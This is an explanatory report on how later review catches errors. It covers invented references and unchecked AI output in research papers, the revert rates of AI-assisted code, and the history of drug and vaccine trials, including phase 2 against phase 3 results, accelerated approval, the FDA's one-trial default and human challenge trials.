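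Researchers whose papers contain invented references tended to publish much less than comparable researchers, but they have since caught up. Zhao's team found that from the pre-2023 period to 2025, these researchers' output grew 1.3 to 3.1 times as fast as that of similar authors, depending on the archive. So a disproportionate share of the extra papers comes from the people who check their work least.

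Editors disagree about what to do with papers with invented references. Two former editors of leading medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, want journals to retract them, partly to frighten other authors into checking. David Resnik, an integrity researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, would first ask how much the false reference matters to the result. His test judges the individual paper more fairly, but an invented reference proves that the authors left some AI output unchecked, so an editor has good reason to wonder whether they left more unchecked.

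### Papers written by AI

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada et al., 2025) describes a test of whether AI can get a whole paper past reviewers. The Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI, but not which ones. One of the three received an average score of 6.33, enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed.

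Three papers are too few to support an estimate, and workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does. The reviewers may also have been right to accept the paper. It reported an idea that hadn't worked, and a sound negative result is useful no matter who wrote it.

As of June 2026, fully automated systems still didn't reliably meet the standards of major conferences, according to Kong and colleagues. But even unreliable systems can cause trouble, because Kong's team estimates that a machine-written paper can cost as little as $15. If a venue accepted one in ten at that price, the sender would spend $150 per acceptance, and reviewers would have to read all ten papers.

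Undeclared AI text is much more common than open tests. NeurIPS ran the detector Pangram on the 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view and often need no experiments. It found AI-generated text throughout 273 of them (28.2%). Audits put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%, so false positives would account for about one of these. Among accepted papers at ICLR 2026, Pangram classed only 1% as AI-generated. That might mean reviewers reject such papers, but it might equally mean people use AI more for opinion pieces than for experimental work. To find out which, NeurIPS would have to compare submitted and accepted papers in the same track.

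### New rules

NeurIPS and ICLR now treat an invented reference as grounds for rejecting a paper, and NeurIPS can revoke an acceptance for it. ArXiv's computer science section no longer takes surveys or position papers until a journal or conference has reviewed and accepted them. In effect, it now relies on reviewers who are already short of time to check the papers that are easiest to produce.

In May 2026 arXiv also announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check AI output. The reason, as quoted in FlowingData (2026), is that "we can't trust anything in the paper". Such evidence includes invented references and notes left in by the model, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. After the ban, some authors will have to pass peer review before arXiv accepts their work, typically for their next three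 papers, according to CERN Courier (2026).

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. ArXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says the hard part is testing and deploying detection tools, because AI changes and users adapt so fast that each tool is useful only briefly.

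The ban may still reduce invented references. The median paper in Sakai's sample has 39 references, which an author can check in an hour or two, or faster with software, and a year's ban is a severe penalty for skipping that check. But an author can run the reference checker and leave the rest of the AI's output unread. Invented references would then become rare while other unchecked errors remained, and outsiders would lose the easiest way to spot careless papers.

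### Code that nobody took back

Software firms run their code, which gives them a check that journals lack. Crashes often show up within hours, and developers can undo a bad change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Developers propose code changes in pull requests, which colleagues usually review before the changes go in. The number of pull requests per developer doubled, but the share that was later undone didn't rise.

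This is better news than anything in the reference audits. If AI had made the code much worse and colleagues had stayed as alert as before, they would have undone a larger share of it. But the revert rate is a product of two things:

revert rate = share of changes that are flawed × share of flawed changes that somebody notices and undoes.

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 changes are flawed and developers revert 40% of the flawed ones. They revert 20 changes, or 2% of the total, and 30 flawed ones remain in the product. If the volume then doubles, the flawed share rises to 10%, and developers, with twice as much to look at, revert only 20% of the flawed changes, they revert 40 of 2,000. The revert rate is still 2%, but 160 flawed changes remain in the product.

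The two effects are unlikely to cancel this neatly, so a stable rate counts in favour of the code, but it isn't conclusive. Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and a security hole may go unnoticed for years. Managers had asked for twice the output, so some developers may have split their work into smaller pull requests, which are easier to get right and also raise the count.

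The firm could learn more by randomly sampling a few hundred surviving changes from before and after the doubling. Engineers would examine each one equally closely, without knowing which period it came from.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan. With a 180% increase, developers were doing more than twice as much coding for each release as they did without AI.

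The gap between code written and code released may exist because reviewers and testers are stopping a lot of bad code, which would protect users. Finished code might also be waiting for review, or much of the extra code might never have been worth releasing. The totals are consistent with all three explanations. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to trace individual unreleased changes and record whether somebody rejected them, left them in a queue or abandoned them.

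## Early trial results compared with later ones

Software firms rarely re-examine changes that passed review, but drug companies usually have to test a promising drug again, for longer and in many more patients. When the early and later results disagree, we can see what the later trial caught.

### How many drugs fail at each stage

Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, gives success rates for 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023, counting a drug separately for each disease. For 1,000 programmes that enter phase 1, those rates imply the following:

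| Stage | Programmes entering | Success rate | Programmes that stop here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 1,000 | 47.3% | 527 |
| Phase 2 | 473 | 28.0% | 341 |
| Phase 3 | 132 | 55.0% | 59 |
| Regulatory review | 73 | 91.8% | 6 |

That leaves 67 approvals, or 6.7%, down from 10.4% in a similar analysis published in 2014. Cancer drugs do worse than average, at 4.7%.

The phase 1 success rate is well below the 70% in the FDA's public guide. This is mainly because companies increasingly enrol patients instead of healthy volunteers and look for early signs that the drug works, so they give up on weak drugs sooner. The share of programmes that got through phase 1 fell from more than 75% in 2006–08 to less than 40% in 2021–23.

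Phase 3 trials stop about ten times as many drug programmes as regulatory review does. This suggests that testing drugs in patients catches more bad ones than examining the paperwork. But the comparison understates what reviewers contribute, because companies seldom submit a drug that has failed its trials, and they run large trials because reviewers will ask for them.

A stopped programme does not always mean that a trial caught a bad drug. Chancellor lists poor market prospects among the leading reasons for dropping a drug. Xtalks' *Clinical Trial Failures of 2026* cites an analysis in which the number of phase 2 and phase 3 trials that companies ended early roughly doubled between 2013 and 2023, with more of the late ones ending for business reasons.

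Still, the phase 3 row gives a rough idea of what would happen if regulators approved drugs after phase 2. They would approve 132 programmes, including the 59 that now fail to get past phase 3. Even if a third of those 59 were sound drugs that companies had dropped for commercial reasons, about 30% of the approvals would be mistakes.

In a study of phase 2 cancer trials, about a third of patients were in a trial whose treatment went on to phase 3, and one in six received a treatment that regulators eventually approved, according to Healio's *1 in 6 patients in phase 2 cancer trials receive therapies* (2025).

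### When phase 3 contradicts phase 2

In January 2017 the FDA published a collection of 22 drugs, vaccines and devices that had looked good in phase 2 and then disappointed in phase 3. FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017) sorts them by what the later trial found:

| Phase 3 result | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit | 14 | Bitopertin for schizophrenia, brivanib for liver cancer, a vaccine against nicotine |
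| Harm | 1 | A long-acting injection of olanzapine for schizophrenia |
| No benefit, and harm | 7 | Torcetrapib for heart disease, semagacestat for Alzheimer's disease, the CoStar stent for narrowed arteries |

Pfizer developed torcetrapib to prevent heart attacks and strokes. People with more HDL cholesterol tend to have less heart disease, and people with more LDL cholesterol tend to have more. Torcetrapib blocks an enzyme that moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL, so it should raise HDL and lower LDL. In phase 2 it did both, although some patients' blood pressure rose slightly.

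For phase 3, Pfizer recruited more than 15,000 people at high risk and gave them a statin plus either torcetrapib or a placebo. HDL rose and LDL fell, as before. But people taking torcetrapib were 25% more likely to have a major cardiac event and 58% more likely to die. The trial ended three years early, after Pfizer had reportedly spent more than $800 million on the drug.

A phase 2 trial had almost no chance of finding those extra deaths. Suppose 1% of patients on placebo die during a trial, and therefore 1.58% of those on the drug. With 200 patients in each group, about two would die on placebo and three on the drug. Following them for three times as long would give about six deaths on placebo and nine or ten on the drug, a difference that could still easily be chance. With 7,500 in each group, about 75 would die on placebo and nearly 120 on the drug.

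### What the later trials did differently

A phase 3 trial usually has more patients than phase 2, follows them for longer, adds a control group if phase 2 had none, and tests whether patients get better instead of measuring a substitute such as cholesterol. The FDA didn't try to work out which of these differences mattered in each case, but its descriptions give some clues.

| Product | Early trial | Later trial | Main differences |
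|---|---|---|---|
| Semagacestat (Alzheimer's disease) | 14 weeks, measuring a protein in the blood | More than 1,500 patients, planned for 18 months, measuring memory and daily functioning | Time and outcome |
| Bitopertin (schizophrenia) | About 320 patients for 8 weeks, measuring symptoms | More than 1,800 patients for a year or more, measuring symptoms | Time and numbers |
| Factor VIIa (bleeding in the brain) | 399 patients, measuring death and disability at 90 days | Nearly 850 patients, measuring death and severe disability at 90 days | Numbers |
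| V710 (vaccine against staph infection) | 206 patients, measuring antibodies for up to a year | Almost 8,000 patients, counting infections for up to 90 days after surgery | Outcome and numbers |
| Allovectin-7 (melanoma) | No control group; tumours shrank in 11.8% of patients | 390 patients; tumours shrank in 4.6%, against 12.3% on existing drugs | Control group |

Patients on semagacestat got worse over many months, while the protein that the drug was supposed to reduce went down. A 14-week trial of any size would probably have missed much of the patients' decline.

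The factor VIIa and V710 trials had to enrol many patients and measure the right outcome, but they didn't have to follow each patient for especially long. Most of the years such a trial takes are spent finding hospitals and enrolling people, so a company that could enrol patients twice as fast would catch the same problem much sooner. This is the best argument for reforms that make trials easier to run.

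Checking the early results more carefully could also have helped in some cases. In a phase 2 trial, the lung cancer drug figitumumab seemed to shrink more tumours than chemotherapy alone. In one phase 3 trial, 5% of patients who took it died from the treatment, compared with 1% on chemotherapy alone. After Pfizer stopped the phase 3 trials, it retracted the phase 2 paper because some patients had been counted as responding without confirmation that their tumours had shrunk. The corrected response rate was lower. An auditor with access to the scans might have found this error before 1,264 patients entered phase 3.

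Of the products in these cases, only the CoStar stent, a drug-coated mesh tube that holds an artery open, reached patients on one continent while regulators on another insisted on a larger trial. European regulators approved it after a small study suggested that it worked as well as its rivals, and doctors there used it widely. The FDA wanted a large randomised trial first. In that trial of 1,700 patients, 11% of those with the CoStar had a heart attack or a re-narrowed artery, or died of cardiac causes, within eight months, compared with 6.9% of those with a rival stent. A cardiologist who used only the CoStar would have had trouble noticing the higher rate, because some patients do badly with any stent.

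Later trials can also change how doctors use a drug without keeping it off the market. The long-acting olanzapine injection worked, but about 0.07% of injections caused heavy sedation or confusion, sometimes hours later. The FDA approved it on condition that medical staff watch patients for three hours after each injection.

The 22 cases don't show how often phase 3 contradicts phase 2. FDA staff picked them from a larger pool to illustrate the value of phase 3, and published the collection when several critics of the agency's standards were being considered to lead it, according to the trade outlet BioPharma Dive. There is no matching list of good drugs that failed phase 3 by chance. The cases do show that a drug can kill people despite a convincing mechanism, good laboratory measurements and a successful phase 2 trial.

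### What happened to cancer drugs after early approval

Accelerated approval allows a larger and less selective comparison, between the early result behind each approval and the confirmatory trial that follows.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined all 129 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs from 2013 to 2023. Each approval covers one drug for one use, so the 129 approvals involved only 59 drugs, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's article *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*.

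For 46 of the approvals, more than five years had passed. The FDA had converted 29 of them (63%) to regular approval. Another 10 (22%) had ended in withdrawal, and 7 (15%) still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years. Only 20 of the 46 (43%) had a confirmatory trial that showed longer survival or better quality of life. Hayes (2024), in *Study: Accelerated approvals leave lingering uncertainty*, gives a breakdown of the converted approvals, which makes it possible to account for all 46:

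| Outcome by mid-2023 | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Longer survival and better quality of life | 7 |
| Longer survival only | 7 |
| Better quality of life only | 6 |
| Regular approval without either | 9 |
| Trial still running | 7 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |

Of the 46 approvals, 43% were for drugs later shown to help patients. For 16 of the other 26, nobody knows whether the drug helps. Seven of those 16 had no final result, and nine got regular approval because of a surrogate, such as the time before a tumour starts growing again. The remaining ten were withdrawn. These come close to being drugs shown not to work, but a withdrawal can also mean that a company gave up on the trial. If all ten were useless, the share of the 46 that help patients lies between 43% and 78%.

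That range is uncomfortably wide after more than five years, and time alone won't narrow it. Of the 48 conversions that Liu's team found over the whole period, 19 were based on longer survival and 21 on progression-free survival, which is how long patients live before the cancer gets worse. Seven were based on tumour shrinkage, with or without a measure of how long it lasted, and one followed a negative trial. All seven conversions for tumour shrinkage date from 2021 or later. If a company measures tumour shrinkage again in its second trial, the extra years of study still don't show whether patients live longer.

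The second trial often enrols different patients too. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the regular approval was for a different use from the original, most often for patients at an earlier stage of treatment. That may help more people, but it can leave open whether the drug helps the patients it was first approved for. Edward Cliff, one of the researchers, adds that the FDA loses much of its leverage once it converts an approval, because it then has more trouble getting further trials finished or withdrawing the drug.

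### Does a late trial mean a weak drug?

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, published by Tibau, Hwang and colleagues in March 2025, covers 166 cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022, with follow-up to August 2024. By then the FDA had converted 102 (61%) to full approval, 30 (18%) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20%) were still awaiting an outcome. The median time was 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

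Among the converted drugs, those that lengthened survival took a median of 2.2 years to convert, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. Doctors can therefore treat a long-overdue confirmatory trial as a warning sign, though some trials are late because the disease is rare or progresses slowly.

Early results sometimes understated the benefits of these drugs. On a European scale of clinical benefit, 12% of the trials behind the original approvals rated high, compared with 47% of the confirmatory trials. Most of the original trials had no control group, and half had 143 patients or fewer, so they had little chance of detecting a survival gain. A regulator that rejected every drug with weak early evidence would have turned away many good ones.

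A 2022 law addresses one cause of delay by allowing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. Drugs whose trial had already started at approval took a median of 2.8 years to convert to regular approval, compared with 5.6 years for those whose trial hadn't. Part of that gap is the head start. Companies may also start trials sooner when they are confident in the drug, in which case forcing a reluctant company to start early would save less than the full 2.8-year difference.

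These figures don't measure the law's effect, because Congress passed it in December 2022 and Tibau's team included approvals only up to that year. The FDA has used its new powers at least once, in February 2024, to withdraw Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. But withdrawals were already getting faster before the law. In Liu's data, the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the study period. The time from accelerated to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6, so companies were taking longer to confirm that successful drugs worked.

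### What patients gained from early access

The strongest evidence for approving cancer drugs early comes from Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*. They estimated how many patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, took a cancer drug between its accelerated approval and its conversion or withdrawal. They compared those patients' expected survival with their expected survival on the standard treatment.

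From 2012 to 2020, about 178,700 patients got early access to drugs for 90 uses. They gained an estimated 76,164 years of life, or about five months each on average. They would have lost that time if the FDA had waited for every confirmatory trial.

Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of the life years gained: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer. The other 87 together added about 24,000 life years. Fewer than half of the patients took a drug that lengthens survival, and 17% took one that later lost its approval for that use. Medicare paid an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each life year gained. The cost per life year ranged from $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

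The estimate is probably somewhat high. When a prescription could have been for several uses, Naci's team assigned it to the one with a proven survival benefit. The team also assumed that older patients in ordinary hospitals do as well as patients in trials. Counting life years leaves out side effects that make life worse without shortening it, but also improvements in quality of life.

Even a much smaller figure would be hard to dismiss, but it wouldn't justify early approval for every kind of drug. People with advanced cancer and few alternatives have little time to wait, and taking a useless drug often harms them less than missing a cure would. Torcetrapib was meant for people who might have lived for decades, and doctors would have prescribed it to millions. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat's thresholds vary with the severity of the disease for much the same reason.

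Nobody could have identified the three winners with certainty in advance, but early trials give some indication. In Tibau's data, drugs whose first trial showed at least an intermediate benefit reached full approval in a median of 2.4 years, compared with 3.8 for those with a low benefit. The FDA could therefore reserve early approval for larger effects and lose relatively little of the gain, although it would sometimes turn away a drug whose benefit a small trial had underestimated.

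### Osteoporosis: good predictions and slow trials

Osteoporosis illustrates Teslo's distinction between a trial's chance of success and its speed, because researchers have an unusually good animal model for it. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and drugs that protect the rats' bones tend to protect women's. By Teslo's figures, 83.7% of osteoporosis drugs succeed in phase 3, compared with an average of 57.8%.

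Trials of osteoporosis drugs typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years, and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Companies have to show that the drug prevents fractures, which are uncommon even among people with weak bones.

Suppose 5,000 women take a drug and 5,000 take a placebo, 1% of those on placebo break a hip each year, and the drug prevents 40% of these fractures. After six months there would be about 25 broken hips in the placebo group and 15 in the drug group, a difference that could be due to chance. After three years there would be about 150 and 90, which is convincing. The rat experiments make it more likely that the drug works, but researchers still have to wait for enough fractures to occur in the trial.

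A company could record the same number of fractures in six months by enrolling 60,000 women. That would be very expensive, and it wouldn't show whether the benefit lasts or whether the drug causes harm after two years.

A good surrogate for fractures would save more time. Bone density is the obvious candidate, and Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept it. The main obstacles were practical rather than scientific. Different companies held the data from past trials, nobody had much reason to pay for pooling them, and the approval route was long and unclear. Nearly all of the 12 years was spent waiting. But researchers could test the surrogate only because earlier companies had run the slow trials and counted the fractures.

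Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development, despite the high success rate. Teslo blames the cost of the trials.

### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares small companies' drug programmes that used AI with similar programmes that didn't. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in phase 1, a much higher share than at comparable companies. In phase 2, they succeeded about as often as the others. By May 2026, too few had finished phase 3 for a comparison.

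The phase 1 result is encouraging, and the phase 2 result makes it more so. If companies had merely pushed weak AI-designed drugs through phase 1, more of them should have failed in phase 2. But the sample is small because IQVIA included only programmes in which it could verify that AI was used. Success rates across the whole industry also haven't changed.

This pattern makes sense given how companies use AI. Most of the programmes used it to design a molecule for a known biological target. A better molecule is likely to be easier to tolerate, which matters a lot in phase 1. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and if it doesn't, a better molecule won't help them either. A smaller number of programmes used AI to find the target itself, and their results will be better evidence of whether AI can improve phase 2 outcomes.

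If we replace the 47.3% phase 1 rate in the first table with 75% and leave the other rates alone, 106 of every 1,000 candidates would win approval instead of 67. That would be a big improvement for companies, but nearly nine in ten candidates would still fail. The calculation is rough because it mixes two datasets, but it is enough to show that Amodei's argument for lighter testing needs better phase 2 and phase 3 results than AI has produced so far.

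### One pivotal trial instead of two

A *pivotal trial* is one that a company relies on to prove that its drug works. Since the 1960s the FDA's standard has been two such trials. In February 2026 Makary, then commissioner, and a senior deputy, Vinay Prasad, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the default would be one. They point out in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that since 1997 the law has let the agency approve a drug on one good trial plus "confirmative evidence". That evidence can come from a second trial, patients' records, or studies of animals, related diseases, similar drugs or how the drug works.

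They acknowledge that two trials have "a powerful theoretical basis to reduce false-positive conclusions", according to BioSpace's *It's Official*. But they argue that companies and the FDA can now put their effort into designing one better trial. They would still ask for two trials in some cases, including when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the trial uses a surrogate endpoint or short-term outcome, according to Pharmacally's *One High-Quality Trial, Not Two*.

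If the FDA required one successful trial instead of two, more good drugs would pass, but so would more useless ones. Suppose half of 1,000 drugs work, and each trial has the usual 80% power and 2.5% false-positive rate. With one trial, 400 good drugs and 12 or 13 useless ones pass. With two, 320 good drugs and almost no useless ones pass. Dropping the second trial therefore lets through six or seven more good drugs for each extra useless one. The trade-off would be worse if fewer of the drugs worked, or if the single trial had a hidden flaw that a second team in other hospitals wouldn't repeat.

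The FDA's 22 cases mostly support having one large trial, since a single phase 3 trial was enough to expose torcetrapib, semagacestat and V710. The exception is Qutenza, a chilli-extract skin patch that the agency had already approved for nerve pain after shingles. The company tested it for nerve pain in people with HIV in two similar trials, and only the first found significant pain relief over 12 weeks. In 2012 an FDA advisory committee reviewed both trials and agreed there was no substantial evidence that the patch worked for this use. Under a one-trial default, the company could have applied after the first trial, using the shingles approval as confirmatory evidence.

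Other cases cast doubt on that kind of supporting evidence. Aliskiren was approved for high blood pressure, but in patients with heart failure it brought no clear benefit and caused more kidney failure. Factor VIIa helps stop bleeding in people with haemophilia, but it gave stroke patients more blood clots without improving their recovery. Figitumumab had worked in animals. Evidence like this can explain a good trial result, but it is a poor substitute for repeating the trial.

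The announcement changed less than it seemed to. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the most common number of supporting studies was already one from 2017 onward. A formal default would still matter to companies planning a trial, because they could count on one study being enough without negotiating.

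It is unclear whether the default still stands. Former senior FDA officials criticised how Makary and Prasad had developed and announced it (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Makary resigned in May 2026. In July his successor, Kyle Diamantas, told Diana DeGette, a senior Democrat in Congress, that some major announcements that had bypassed the agency's guidance procedure were not official policy (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*). These included policies that Makary had published in medical journals.

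The one-trial default was published in a journal, so it may be among the policies the letter disavowed, but coverage of the letter leaves this unclear. BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements* (2026) noted that Diamantas hadn't released the letter, which left companies and patients unsure where they stood. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Diamantas then resigned, effective 4 December, and that Sara Brenner is the next acting commissioner. Even if she drops the default, FDA reviewers can still approve drugs on a single trial under the 1997 law, as they often did before Makary arrived.

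## Challenge trials compared with field trials

In a *challenge trial*, researchers give healthy volunteers a vaccine or a comparison product, then infect them on purpose. This saves time because in an ordinary *field trial*, researchers vaccinate people and wait for some of them to catch the disease, which can take years.

### How a challenge trial runs

*Efficacy and immunogenicity of a Vi-tetanus toxoid conjugate vaccine* (Jin, Gibani and colleagues, 2017) describes a challenge trial of a new typhoid vaccine in Oxford. The team used a typhoid strain from a long-term carrier in Baltimore. Earlier volunteers had swallowed the same strain, so the team could predict that 60 to 75% of unprotected people would fall ill.

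The dose in a challenge trial has to make most unvaccinated people ill without overwhelming a good vaccine. About 60 years ago, researchers gave volunteers a million or more typhoid bacteria, which overwhelmed vaccines that worked in ordinary use. The Oxford team gave 10,000 to 50,000, after a drink of bicarbonate to stop stomach acid from killing the bacteria.

The team considered 1,486 people, gave 207 a medical screening and enrolled 112. It turned away anyone who had already had typhoid or a typhoid vaccine, or had lived for a long time where the disease is common. About four weeks after vaccination, 104 of the volunteers swallowed typhoid bacteria. They lived at home and came in for blood tests every day for two weeks. Infections that spread through the air need stricter isolation. Volunteers in a tuberculosis challenge trial would have to live in a biosafe facility, according to *Exploring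 the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models*.

A volunteer counted as a case after 12 hours of fever at 38°C or more, or if typhoid bacteria appeared in the blood. Cases started antibiotics at once, and everyone else started them on day 14. Each volunteer needed only about six weeks from vaccination to the end of the challenge, but the team took almost 15 months to enrol them all.

### Why a few dozen volunteers are enough

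Researchers learn whether a vaccine works mainly from the people who fall ill, so the size of a trial depends on how common illness is:

people needed ≈ cases needed ÷ share of people who fall ill.

The Oxford team assumed that 65% of unvaccinated volunteers would get typhoid and wanted an 80% chance of detecting a vaccine that prevents 60% of cases. In a later field trial, which *Efficacy of Typhoid Conjugate Vaccine in Nepal* describes, 38 of 10,014 children without the vaccine had confirmed typhoid within a year, or 0.38%. The same calculation with that rate gives a very different trial:

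| | Challenge trial | One-year field trial |
|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated people who fall ill | 65% | 0.38% |
| Vaccinated people who fall ill | 26% | 0.15% |
| People needed in each group | 30 | About 9,000 |
| Expected cases in both groups together | 27 | 48 |

The field trial needs 300 times as many people to produce fewer than twice as many cases.

### Products that researchers tested both ways

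| Product | Challenge trials | Later trials or use |
|---|---|---|
| Typhoid conjugate vaccine | 54.6% fewer cases in British adults | 81.6% fewer cases in Nepalese children |
| Cholera vaccine (strain CVD 103-HgR) | About 90% protection after ten days and 80% after three months in American adults | 80% protection in an epidemic in Micronesia, none found in a trial in Indonesia |
| MVA-BN-RSV, a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus | At least 51.8% fewer infections in adults aged 18 to 50 | 42.9% fewer cases of lung disease with three or more symptoms in older adults, not statistically significant |
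| Presatovir, a drug against the same virus | Two thirds less virus over the course of the infection | No significant benefit in hospital or transplant patients |

The typhoid trial made the vaccine look worse than it is. Jin and colleagues think the dose of bacteria was probably larger than most people normally encounter, so it may have overwhelmed some volunteers' immunity. Daily blood tests also picked up mild infections that a field trial would miss. When the team counted only people who had a fever and then bacteria in the blood, which is closer to how a clinic finds typhoid, the vaccine's efficacy rose to 87.1%. But they chose that definition after seeing the data, and the confidence interval runs from 47 to 97%.

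The trial also did little to show which typhoid vaccine was better. An older vaccine was 52.0% effective, almost the same as the new one. In children in the field, the new vaccine prevents about 80% of cases and the older one about 60%, according to *Molecular correlates of vaccine-induced protection against typhoid fever*. The Oxford team had warned that its trial was too small to compare them.

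Even so, the result helped persuade the World Health Organization's vaccine advisers to recommend typhoid conjugate vaccines before results from the large field trials were available, according to *Controlled human infectious models, a path forward in uncovering immunological correlates*. Besides the data from 112 volunteers, the advisers had evidence that a similar vaccine had prevented 89% of cases among young children in Vietnam and that the new one produced strong antibody responses.

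#### Cholera

The FDA approved the cholera vaccine Vaxchora in 2016, largely on the evidence of a challenge trial in American adults. *Unblocking Human Challenge Trials for Faster Progress* (Fraser-Urquhart and Morrison, 2024) points out that cholera is too rare in the United States for a field trial there, and that the company was making the vaccine for travellers. The volunteers therefore resembled the people who would use it.

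The American volunteers in the challenge trials differed from people who live where cholera is common. *Cholera*, a review of immunity and vaccines, reports that the vaccine strain produces weaker antibody responses in those places. An earlier manufacturer sold two strengths for this reason, with about ten times as many bacteria in the version for developing countries. The stronger version seemed to work in Micronesia, but a randomised trial in Indonesia found no protection. The review suggests that so many people in Indonesia were vaccinated that the unvaccinated were partly protected too, which would hide the vaccine's effect. That may be right, but more challenge trials in Americans could not have settled the question.

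#### Respiratory syncytial virus

Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) gives most healthy adults a cold but can put infants and old people in hospital. The Danish company Bavarian Nordic developed the vaccine MVA-BN-RSV for people aged 60 and over. *Immune Responses to Respiratory Syncytial Virus Vaccines* reports that 74 adults aged 18 to 50 took part in the challenge trial. American and European regulators had put the vaccine on priority routes before the phase 3 results came out.

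In phase 3, the vaccine prevented 59.0% of cases of lung disease with at least two symptoms, but the estimate for three or more symptoms ranged from −16% to 72%. It had to succeed on both measures, and the company stopped developing it. Such wide ranges only show how uncertain the average is, although *Analyzing Differences in Viral Dynamics Between Vaccinated and Unvaccinated RSV Patients* interprets them as a sign that some people get good protection and others little. The vaccine probably gave some protection, as the challenge trial had suggested, but it wasn't good enough for old people at risk of serious illness, in whom rival vaccines prevent an estimated 90% of lung disease. A trial in healthy younger adults could hardly have shown that, because few of them would get lung disease from the virus.

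Presatovir failed more clearly. *Immunomodulation in Respiratory Syncytial Virus Infection* reports that infected volunteers who took it in the challenge trial produced 6.9 grams of mucus, compared with 15.1 grams on placebo, and had milder symptoms. Its maker, Gilead, then tested it in people in hospital with RSV and in lung and bone marrow transplant patients. It didn't significantly reduce the amount of virus in any of these groups, according to *Structural Insight into Paramyxovirus and Pneumovirus Entry Inhibition*.

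Timing is the most likely explanation. Researchers knew the hour each volunteer was exposed to the virus, and they started treatment when a test confirmed infection, or after five days at the latest. Patients usually reach hospital after several days of symptoms, when there is less illness left for an antiviral to prevent. Transplant patients also take drugs that suppress the immune system, which makes it harder for them to clear any virus that remains after treatment.

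### The British COVID-19 study

In March 2021, researchers led by Imperial College London began exposing 36 unvaccinated volunteers aged 18 to 29 to the virus that causes COVID-19. Of the 34 whose results they analysed, 18 became infected. Nobody became seriously ill. The study aimed to find a dose that would infect people safely and reliably, and did not test a vaccine.

By then Britain had been vaccinating the public for three months. Pfizer and BioNTech had started their phase 3 trial in July 2020, enrolled more than 43,000 people and reported in November that the vaccine worked. The virus was spreading so fast that enough participants caught it within a few months to show whether the vaccine worked.

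A challenge trial might have given an answer two or three months sooner than the large field trial if researchers had had a strain and a dose ready by the summer of 2020. If half of the unvaccinated volunteers were infected, about 15 people in each group would have been enough to detect a vaccine that prevented 95% of infections. But the FDA also wanted at least half of the people in the field trial followed for two months after their last dose, to look for side effects, so it would have needed most of that trial anyway. A challenge trial in healthy people in their twenties also couldn't have shown whether the vaccine prevented deaths among 80-year-olds.

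A challenge trial could have contributed more by weeding out bad vaccine candidates. *Exploring the acceptability of controlled human infection with SARSCoV2*, a public consultation, argued that such a trial, with tens of volunteers, could save companies from spending millions on a large trial of a vaccine that doesn't work. A challenge trial would also have helped if infections had fallen too low for field trials to finish.

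The research continues, though less urgently. MUSICC, an international project led by Imperial, began looking for volunteers for its second challenge study in August 2026. Its researchers hope to develop vaccines that stop people from catching and spreading coronaviruses, which existing vaccines do poorly.

### The ethical argument

Challenge trials have a good safety record. Fraser-Urquhart and Morrison cite a review of trials from 1980 to 2023 that found no deaths and 24 serious adverse events among more than 15,000 participants, none of which led to more than a short hospital stay. Both work for 1Day Sooner, which campaigns for challenge trials, and Fraser-Urquhart has taken part in two, for COVID-19 and salmonella. With no deaths in 15,000 people, the average risk of death is unlikely to be above 1 in 5,000. But researchers choose infections they can treat or that go away on their own,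 so the record is a poor guide to the risk from a new virus.

In *A Landmark Moment for Pertussis Vaccine Development*, Andrew Catchpole argues that a challenge trial can be more ethical than a field trial. Doctors watch the volunteers closely and can treat them immediately, whereas people who fall ill in a field trial may be diagnosed late. Catchpole wrote as chief scientist of hVIVO, a company whose business is running challenge trials. The typhoid trials give his argument some support. In the Oxford challenge trial, 50 adults developed typhoid under the trial's broad definition, all under daily medical care. In the Nepal field trial, 45 children developed typhoid, 38 of them in the group without the typhoid vaccine.

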